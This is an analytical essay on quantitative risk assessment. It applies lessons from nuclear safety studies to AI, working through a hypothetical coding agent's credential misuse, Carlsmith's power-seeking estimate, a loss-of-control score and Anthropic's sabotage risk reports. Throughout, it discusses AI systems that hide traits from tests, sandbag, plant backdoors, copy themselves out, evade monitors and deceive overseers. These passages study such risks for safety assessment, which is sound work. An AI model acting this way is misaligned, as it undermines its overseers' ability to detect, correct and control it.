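The treatment of common-cause failure was one of the main weaknesses of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 estimate of the chance of a core melt. The study used a separate model for shared failures, and that model became controversial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group that included critics and defenders of the study. The group's report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), called the treatment of common-cause failure inadequate. The group was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes, which can disable several systems at once, added as little to the risk as the study had concluded.

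The study had also made cautious assumptions and given no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, so Lewis and colleagues could not say whether its estimate was too high or too low. They were certain, however, that the study had understated its uncertainty. Lewis repeated this in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, adding that he thought the study's leader, Norman Rasmussen, agreed. According to the National Research Council, Rasmussen had warned in 1976 that the study's assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate human acts.

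Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply on behalf of the industry, argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Lewis and colleagues disagreed about the average but agreed that the error bars were too narrow. They still wanted the commission to use fault trees and event trees more, although one member of the group doubted that these methods could show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

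### Copies of one model

The coding agent's 2,000,000 tasks all run on the same model, so if one copy will misuse a key in a certain situation, the rest will too. In a company with 100 engineers, each has a different temperament, and one engineer's dishonesty is little evidence about the others.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a trait that the company's tests do not trigger. With the trait, it makes an attempt in 1% of real opportunities, and without it, never. The average propensity is 0.1%, so the expected number of events at a 5% success probability is still one. But the year's events are no longer independent:

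| | Independent attempts at 0.1% | 10% chance of a shared trait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 10% |
| Average number if there is at least one | 1.6 | 10 |
| Chance of five or more | 0.4% | 9.7% |

A manager who wants to avoid any event at all will prefer the right-hand column, while one who is worried about several failures in the same year will prefer the left.

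Many attempts at once can also weaken the safeguards. If the agent has the trait, it would make about 200 attempts in the year. In the company's trials, live systems carried out 20% of the attempted changes, and engineers failed to reverse 25% of those within a day. At those rates, 40 changes would be carried out and 10 would last more than a day. If a faulty software update provoked most of the attempts in the same week, the engineers might reverse only half of the changes in time, and 20 would last. The expected number of events, averaged over agents with and without the trait, would then rise from one to two.

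More tests of the same kind would not change the 10% chance that the agent has the trait, because they do not trigger it, but early use could. An agent with the trait would make about four attempts in its first 385 opportunities, roughly a week's worth. If the company can detect failed attempts as well as successful ones, a week without any would lower the chance from 10% to about 0.2%. This assumes that the trait is active from the start. A trait that appears only during outages could remain hidden for months.

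Copies can also influence each other. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge, later agents followed instructions that an earlier one had posted publicly. Factors in a written assessment can be linked in a similar way when they share an assumption. In an Anthropic risk report, one assumption supports several factors, so if it is wrong, all of those factors are wrong too.

### Stratifying and testing together

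The simplest remedy for the covariance error is to stratify, which means dividing the opportunities into groups with similar safeguards, multiplying the factors within each group and adding the results. The groups have to be based on features that exist before any attempt, such as whether a system has automatic alerts or whether an engineer is on duty.

Stratifying also shows where to test. If 300 of the 3,000 tests are at poorly guarded systems, observing zero attempts gives an upper bound of 8.2 events a year. The company can lower this bound by dividing the tests in proportion to each group's number of opportunities times its success probability. That product is 18,000 × 1% = 180 for the well-guarded group and 2,000 × 41% = 820 for the poorly guarded one, so 540 tests should go to well-guarded systems and 2,460 to poorly guarded ones. Zero attempts would then give an upper bound of one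 event a year, however the agent divides its attempts between the two groups. This matches the company's original figure without assuming that propensity and success are independent.

This works only if the company has found the right groups. The agent may respond to something the company did not record, such as a developer's comment in the code that nobody maintains a system. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that perform acceptably across all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. For the coding agent, that means assuming all 20 attempts happen where the agent is most likely to succeed. If the company can lower the success probability at poorly guarded systems from 41% to 1%, this worst case falls from 8.2 events to 0.2.

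Another remedy is to test propensity and success together, by giving the agent ordinary tasks with safeguards working and counting how often the harm occurs. This avoids multiplying separate estimates of the two, but it is a weak test of rare events. Zero harmful events in 3,000 tests would still leave an upper bound of 0.1% per opportunity, or 20 events a year.

Testing the link between the factors is more efficient. In its success trials, the company told the agent which system to change. It could instead offer ten systems, one of them poorly guarded, and let the agent choose. If the agent succeeds in 5% of trials when the company picks a system at random and in 20% when the agent picks, it can evidently tell weak safeguards from strong ones. This would show that the agent is able to choose a good opportunity, but not that it is inclined to.

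The company can also look at where past attempts happened. An earlier version of the agent made 15 attempts in 3,000 tests. Suppose 10% of those tests involved poorly guarded systems, but 6 of the 15 attempts did. If guarding made no difference to whether the agent made an attempt, the chance of six or more attempts on poorly guarded systems would be about 0.2%. Averaged over the 15 attempts, the success probability is 40% × 41% + 60% × 1%, or 17%. If the current agent divided its attempts the same way, the estimate would rise from 1 event a year to 3.4.

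### Putting shared causes into the simulation

The company's simulation draws each input separately, which builds in the assumption that they are independent. To remove it, the company draws the shared causes first:

1. Draw whether the agent has a hidden trait, and whether an update has improved its tools.
2. Draw an attempt rate and a success probability for each group of opportunities, given those results.
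3. Draw whether a shared failure disables several safeguards at once.
4. Multiply within each group, add the results, and draw the number of events for the year.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has the hidden trait, which makes it attempt the harm in 10% of poorly guarded opportunities and nowhere else. The average propensity and success probability are still 0.1% and 5%. But the expected number of events is 8.2, the chance of at least one is 10%, and an agent with the trait would cause about 82 in a year. Multiplying the averages gives one expected event and a 63% chance of at least one, which understates the expected harm and overstates the chance that any event occurs.

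The 10% probability that the trait is present is a judgment, and the expected number of events changes in proportion to it. At 1%, the company would expect 0.82 events a year, with a 99% chance of none. It should therefore report the results for several probabilities, along with the 82 events a year expected if the trait is present, since that number does not depend on how likely the trait is.

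## Missing pathways, too many steps and multiplied scores

Even if the coding agent's company measured every input correctly and allowed for the links between them, its estimate could still be wrong because the fault tree might be missing a pathway. The tree includes two ways for the agent to get a credential, from a file and from a credential store. Suppose there is a third, where another agent holds a key and would pass it on if asked. The engineers who labelled transcripts would not have noticed this route unless the coding agent had asked. If the route exists in 10,000 tasks a year, and the agent attempts it in 0.1% of them and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, it adds 0.5 expected events a year. The company's simulation gave a mean of 0.36, so the true figure would be 0.86.

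Leaving out a pathway can only lower the estimated total, because no pathway can contribute a negative number of events. The omission matters more as the known risks shrink. If the company blocked 99% of the events on the two pathways it knew about, its estimate would fall from 0.36 to 0.0036, but the true figure would fall only from 0.86 to about 0.5.

Two teams can estimate how many pathways are missing by listing them separately and comparing the lists. Suppose the first team lists eight and the second lists six, with four on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways, so its six are probably about half of all pathways, which suggests a total of 12. Together the teams have listed ten, so about two are missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the pathways that are hardest to imagine.

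### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat a missing pathway as one of several ways in which a risk calculation can fail. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is not. Then

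P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million. This makes the overall probability about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate, but Ord and colleagues offer some evidence. One statistical model of biomedical papers put the retraction rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and give examples of each going wrong:

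- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- **Model:** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

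Castle Bravo is the closest to a fault tree with a missing branch, since the omitted reaction supplied most of the explosion's energy.

Their main test case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived could consider the evidence. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

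Smaller probability estimates are even more sensitive to the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a black hole from a later collider would cause a disaster. If the chance of a flaw in the argument and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each only one in a trillion, the result would still be 10^−24, which is 16 orders of magnitude above 10^−40.

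Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is close to zero, an error is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because nearly any other value would be higher. They also considered the chance that their own argument is flawed. If there were a 90% chance that readers should take a one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure was one in a million, the overall estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

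The weak point is P(X | ¬A), because the result is proportional to it and, according to Ord and colleagues, we have very little idea what value to give it. A flaw in an argument for safety does not make the activity dangerous. For example, the researchers who corrected the collider argument concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

For the coding agent, the correction matters more when the calculated risk is low. At the current 26% chance of at least one event a year, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed hardly matters. But suppose better safeguards cut the calculated risk to 1 in 100,000, and the risk would be 10% if the argument were flawed. With the same 1% chance of a flaw, the overall risk would be about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the calculated risk further, to 1 in a million, would barely change this, but halving the chance of a flaw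 would nearly halve it.

Ord and colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculations, and setting a team that argues for danger against one that tries to be objective. Independent arguments for the same conclusion also help. The collider's black-hole analysis used three: any black holes would evaporate; if they didn't evaporate, they could not shed their electric charge; and stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. The coding agent's company could support its calculation with a separate argument, such as one based on a limit on how much damage any single credential allows.

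### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dividing a pathway into more steps can also make the estimate too low. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 11%, and ten steps at 90% give 35%. Someone who lists enough steps and is reluctant to put any of them above 90% will conclude that almost any outcome is unlikely.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage and a 2% chance of passing all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

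Yudkowsky describes three errors. People often fail to condition each probability on success at all the earlier stages, and even those who try adjust their estimates too little when they only imagine that success. People also overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat optional stages as necessary. Finally, they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

An invented example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and there is a 50% chance that the people behind it are very capable. Each step has a 99% chance of success if they are and a 61% chance if they aren't. The overall chance of success at any one step is therefore 80%, and multiplying ten of these gives 11%. The correct answer is 46%, because very capable people will probably complete all ten steps. After nine successes, the chance of a tenth is more than 98%, which would seem overconfident to anyone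 who had started from 80%.

This error makes the estimated risk too low if the analyst's steps lead to a harm, and too high if they are conditions for staying safe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example in AI is by Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it:

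| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
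| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the 5% figure in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He describes the numbers as unstable, since low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly, so raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would bring the result to 12%.

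Carlsmith acknowledged that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, and that adding premises tends to lower the result. He also acknowledged that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for other routes. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had deliberately made his probabilities consistent across versions.

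In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI researcher Nate Soares objects that an estimator who tries to look reasonably uncertain, at about 50% per step, will get 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three, and that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he takes the gap as a sign that he made the same error. He also shows that the same method can make the risk look high. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, then moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give only a 22.5% chance of survival.

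Carlsmith replied that survival does not strictly require all three, since a less competent community might solve an easy problem. He also argued that some claims do require many things to be true. For example, an analyst should multiply probabilities to find the tiny chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Failing to break such a claim into steps can hide how much it requires. Carlsmith's remedy for correlated steps is to make their shared cause a premise. In Silver's case, this would have meant asking how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

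Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method more generally. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities and looked for other routes. He added that people routinely multiply steps to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and do much better than if they guessed the total. Yudkowsky's two examples were too few to show that the method usually fails.

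Kaufman's sales example works well because businesses have data on each step. The coding agent's company also has only a few factors and a measurement for each. Its engineers count how many of the changes carried out by the live system last a day, so they don't have to imagine how success at earlier steps should affect their estimate. The fallacy is a greater danger for estimates like Carlsmith's, where every number is a judgment. Even then, separate steps show where people disagree. Soares and Carlsmith differ most on the fifth of the six premises, which Soares puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 40%. Readers can also update the result. If they now consider the first two premises certain and keep Carlsmith's other four estimates, it becomes 9.9%.

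### A loss-of-control score

Some assessments multiply scores that are not probabilities at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, give each model a single score for the risk that it will operate durably beyond effective human control. They divide the risk into three factors with 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks:

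| Factor | Aspects | Tasks | Examples of what the tasks measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy | 10 | how often the model asks for missing information, how soon it abandons a correct answer under pressure |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | autonomy, hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats | 8 | accuracy on exam questions, share of software problems solved |
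| Monitoring evasion (E) | situational awareness, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 | fall in accuracy when a prompt mentions evaluation, share of debates in which it persuades another model of a falsehood |

Every task gives a result from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues average the tasks for each aspect, then the aspects for each factor, and multiply:

score = M × C × E

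They multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all of them together. A capable model with bad motives, for example, remains controllable if it cannot evade monitoring. The 13 models they tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

To test whether the score predicts anything, they built 20 simulated scenarios in four areas: an AI altering itself or gaining resources beyond its authority, undermining rival agents, pursuing hidden goals, and working with other AIs to get around restrictions. Each scenario had 20 versions, making 400 test cases. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful act and the monitor, an older model (GPT-4.1), did not catch it.

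Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, but with so few models this is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also calculated a separate score for each scenario from the three aspects it involved, one per factor. Across all combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, and within the four areas it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The score is therefore better for predicting which models fail more often than for predicting where a given model will fail.

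The results are good evidence that tests needing fairly few resources can rank models by how often they fail in longer simulations. The score also helped Huang and colleagues choose a remedy. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on the three motives where it scored above 0.3, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives lowered the rate by the same amount but damaged the model's general abilities more. Adding a monitor with information about the model's main methods of evasion lowered the rate to 22%.

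The correlation of 0.84 does not show that a score of 0.1 means a 10% risk. It would be the same if every model failed a thousand times less often, because dividing all the failure rates by the same number does not change the correlation. The two scales differ even in the simulations, where Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases but no model scored above 0.17. Huang and colleagues describe the scores as below a level that might enable loss of control, but their experiment does not establish what that level is.

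The product is not a probability because its parts are not probabilities of successive events. Half of the curiosity score is how often a model asks for clarification of ambiguous requests, which is often what a user would want. Suppose a model has a motive score of 0.3 and its other two factor scores are 0.6 and 0.4, giving a product of 0.072. If it began asking for clarification every time instead of never, its motive score would rise to 0.4 and the product would rise by a third to 0.096, even though the change might well make the model safer.

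Averaging also gives a model that scores 0.9 for hacking and zero for the other two capabilities the same capability score as one that scores 0.3 for each, although the first may be much more dangerous if a harm requires only hacking. In a fault tree, alternative capabilities would sit under an OR gate. The scenario scores partly avoid the averaging problem by using only the relevant aspects.

The score also has no exposure rate, so multiplying 0.1 by the coding agent's 20,000 opportunities would give a meaningless figure of 2,000 harmful events a year. The simulations were designed to provoke failure, and in one, the system prompt told the agent to keep a hidden copy of some attack code. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed and that multiplying the factors leaves out finer interactions between them. For now, the coding agent's company could use such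 a score to choose between two models or decide which to test more thoroughly, but not to supply any number in its risk calculation.

### Harms without an attempt or a failed part

The methods so far assume that someone can identify an attempt. Suppose instead that the company widens the coding agent's permissions a little each month because each request looks reasonable. After a year, the agent can change most live systems with its own credentials, and it makes so many changes that nobody could review or undo them all. It has never used a credential without authority, so the fault tree records no harm, but the company has lost much of its control over its systems.

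Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, looks for problems of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, such as an engineer or a monitoring program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they receive.
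3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

For the coding agent, one control action is an engineer's order to stop it. The order might come too late because the alert was slow, or never come because the engineer on duty lacks the authority to give it. If the agent makes one change a minute and an alert takes 30 minutes, the agent will make about 30 changes before anyone sees the first. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that AI systems can create hazards in this way even when every component behaves as intended.

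Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They used one of the related methods to examine what published safety frameworks leave out, and found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. They also found no named owner for the policies behind several safeguards, such as the list of commands an agent may run. Code reviewers check each change separately, so they might not notice that many small changes had together weakened security. Carlucci and colleagues note that developers may have internal arrangements they haven't published. They used the other method to study how ordinary variation in daily work can gradually weaken safeguards.

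One argument is that fault trees and event trees are poorly suited to gradual loss of control, because they trace an accident to failed parts and a clear triggering event. This is somewhat overstated, since a fault tree can include events that are not malfunctions, such as a late alert. Its main limitation is that it describes the system at one time. It can include the probability that nobody reverses a change within a day, but not how that probability rises as engineers who see hundreds of harmless alerts stop reading them carefully.

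STPA does not itself provide probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues consider step-by-step probabilities unworkable for loss of control at present, because there is no agreed way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no sufficiently mature test of propensity. They also warn that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. A system with a longer list of hazards is therefore not necessarily more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address whether a model's aims are aligned with human ones or whether developers should build more capable systems, and that it does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents.

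The coding agent's company can still use the results in its calculation. If STPA identifies a discrete event, such as an alert going to someone who cannot stop the agent, the company can add it to the fault tree and measure how often it happens in drills. For gradual changes, it can track quantities such as the number of live systems the agent may alter, the share of its changes that a person reviews, and the time from alert to response. It can set a limit for each in advance, then reduce the agent's permissions or repeat the risk estimate if any quantity crosses its limit.

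## How published risk reports reach an overall judgment

The coding agent's company can estimate each factor numerically because it is worried about one fairly ordinary harm on systems it controls. Developers of the most capable models also have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, and they mostly describe that risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic has published a series of these assessments since October 2025. METR has reviewed several of them and written its own, which covers four companies.

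### From pathway ratings to a two-part argument

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as practice for duties that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. They considered indirect harm, in which misaligned actions that the model takes on its own contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

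Anthropic reached its overall judgment by rating how much reassurance the evidence gave about each risk pathway. It was strongly reassured about pathways that need long, reliable and undetected execution, and less so about the others. A model with a 97% chance of getting through each step unnoticed would complete a 100-step plan only 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would do so 90% of the time, so a small improvement at each step can remove this kind of reassurance quickly.

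The pilot also claimed to cover future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The Reactor Safety Study had declined to extend its estimate to reactors not yet built. A developer that releases models every few months has more reason to try to cover future ones, but the argument about long plans holds only while the limits on the models' skill remain.

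In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader risk report. The broader report is organised much like a Bayesian calculation, but in words. Anthropic began with what it expected before testing the model, based on its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers had found it to deliberately produce coherently or subtly misaligned models. It then added the results of its alignment assessment, which found limited context-dependent misalignment but no dangerous coherent goals. Finally, it assessed eight pathways separately.

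The final estimate depends on both the starting estimate and the test results. If assessors start with a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and their tests would reveal such an aim 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.4%. If the developer had trained the model in a new way, experience with earlier models would count for less, and the starting estimate might be 10%. The same clean tests would then lower it to 2.2%.

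In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview using its two-part argument about attempts and success, and did not rely on limited access to rule out any pathway. It gave the same overall risk rating as in February, "very low", but judged the risk "higher than for previous models" and said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

### The August 2026 decomposition

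In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic replaced the two-part argument with a formula. The report covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. Only the first has a formal decomposition. The report applies to two models as of 15 July 2026: Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model that was slightly more capable overall.

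The quantity to estimate is the expected catastrophic harm that these models' misalignment would cause and that nobody would prevent or contain. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

total = harm through eight listed pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

The pathways fall into four pairs:

| What the model would undermine | Pathways |
|---|---|
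| Safety research | holding back effort across many tasks (sandbagging); sabotaging particular projects |
| Future models | hiding backdoors in code that would help later misaligned models; poisoning later models' training data |
| Control over the model itself | copying itself out and operating independently; running persistently inside the company without permission |
| Other organisations | undermining research at other large AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

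Claim 7 of the report is that the list of pathways is good enough for the harm through unlisted pathways to be low. This claim has the weakest kind of support in the report, because it rests on the authors having thought carefully and found nothing else important. They could test it by having a second team draw up its own list without seeing theirs. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, because inserting a capable backdoor without detection would be hard and few people would have a motive to try.

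For the listed pathways, Anthropic separates three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind it has already observed. Unknown severe misalignment can be either pervasive or context-dependent. The risk from each kind is a product:

risk = P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if it exists × P(nobody mitigates the harm)

Most of the numbered claims support one or more of these terms:

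| Kind of misalignment | It exists | Harm if it exists | Harm goes unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high, because Anthropic has observed it | low (Claim 2) | low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | very low (Claim 3) | no rating | somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | low in combination with the next term (Claim 4) | low in combination with the previous term (Claim 4) | low (Claim 5) |

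A different term keeps the risk low in each row. Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that what it has seen is not catastrophic. It thinks the models were trying too hard to do well at their assigned task. It cautions that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during the UK AI Security Institute's tests when the report came out.

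For pervasive misalignment, nearly all the weight rests on the claim that it does not exist. Anthropic gives no low rating for the harm it would cause and considers it only "somewhat likely" that anyone would mitigate that harm. Claim 3 has four supports:

- Earlier models trained in similar ways have not shown severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the resulting behaviour was not subtle and would have been easy to notice.
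- A model is unlikely to become misaligned in training without showing signs of it there.
- The alignment assessment gave misalignment many chances to appear.

Anthropic says these four pieces of evidence individually support a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together support "very unlikely". The more independent they are, the better they justify the stronger phrase. Suppose an assessor starts at 50%, and any one of the four would cut the odds by a factor of four, lowering the probability to 20%. If all four were independent, together they would lower it to 0.4%. If they all relied on the same observation, it would stay at 20%.

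Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, has similar but weaker support, because testers could more easily miss misalignment that appears only on some inputs. A further argument is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models are not capable enough to do so. This is the same argument as the pilot's about long plans, and it will likewise weaken as models improve.

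### Repeated attempts and incomplete safeguards

Claim 5, about mitigation, separates harms that Anthropic can reverse from harms that it can't. For most reversible harms from internal use, the argument is a chain of conditional steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would probably happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would probably detect at least one of those, and it could then probably stop or repair the harm.

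Ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of detection, have a 97% chance of revealing the problem. But repeated attempts don't make detection more likely if they all take place where nobody is looking.

Repeated attempts are less reassuring when a single success can't be undone, as when a model copies itself to outside computers. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, a 30% chance of being detected, which leads the developer to shut the model down, and a 65% chance of having no effect. A model that keeps trying has a 5/35, or about 14%, chance of succeeding before it is detected. If the harm is reversible, detecting a later attempt can still lead the developer to the earlier success. This is a good reason to argue the two cases separately, as Anthropic did.

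The mitigation term also has to reflect where the safeguards run. In the same report's section on weapons, Anthropic disclosed a gap in coverage. The gap began in May 2025 and lasted about eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even a small gap can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attempts it screens, but 2% of use bypasses it. If attempts are spread evenly across all use, about 3% get through instead of 1%, and two-thirds of those come from the unfiltered 2%.

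### One claim under several terms

Most of the table depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, which is not listed in it. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. A model with such capabilities could plan and act against its developer without leaving noticeable evidence.

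Much of the report's reasoning is that Anthropic would have seen signs of a problem if there were one, and it has not. This reasoning is sound if the models cannot hide such signs. In the earlier example, clean tests lowered the chance of a dangerous aim from 2% to 0.4% because the tests would reveal such an aim 80% of the time. If the model could hide its aim well enough that the tests would reveal it only 20% of the time, the same clean results would lower the chance only to 1.6%.

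Covert capabilities would raise the other two terms as well. A model that can hide is more likely to complete a harmful plan, and the developer is less likely to stop it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, and the other probabilities are as follows:

| | Without covert capabilities | With covert capabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous aim exists, after clean tests | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.52% |
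| It would lead to catastrophe unless stopped | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Nobody stops it | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| Product of the three | 0.008% | 0.72% | 0.020% |

Multiplying within each column and then averaging gives the correct risk, 0.079%, or about 1 in 1,300. Multiplying the averages gives 0.020%, or about 1 in 5,000, which is too low by a factor of four. About 90% of the risk comes from the one chance in ten that Claim 1 is wrong. Multiplying an average propensity by an average success probability is the same error, except that there the link between the two numbers is weakly guarded systems rather than a shared assumption.

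These numbers also show where more work would help. Halving the 10% chance of covert capabilities would cut the total by about 45%, while halving the chance that nobody stops a model without covert capabilities would cut it by less than 5%.

An assessor could therefore first split the analysis by whether Claim 1 is true, instead of treating it as one claim among eight, and give an overall rating for each case. Readers who doubted the claim would then know the rating if it were false. Anthropic does list four limitations. The first is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would also weaken the evidence for Claim 1. The other two are that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than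 expected.

Some of Anthropic's own disclosures bear directly on Claim 1. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points to several, including training that exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. If a developer rewards a model partly for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it goes on to do. Reading the reasoning, one of the main ways to check whether a model is hiding something, then gives weaker evidence. The disclosure about training doesn't show that the models had learned to hide anything.

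### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the decision was close and did not rest on one decisive finding.

The February reports covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but by July Anthropic's most capable models were Mythos 5 and Model 2. In April, Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview as riskier than its predecessors. Greater capability weakens the argument that a catastrophe would take more skill than the models have. A hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had also made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment arises only when researchers deliberately train for it.

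Although none of this shows that a catastrophe was close, the case for "very low" had weakened in several places. That alone made moving to "low" reasonable, because a rating has to reflect the strength of the argument as well as its conclusion. Without numbers, though, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has grown by half or tenfold. Some of the increase had also happened by April, when the label stayed the same.

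### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

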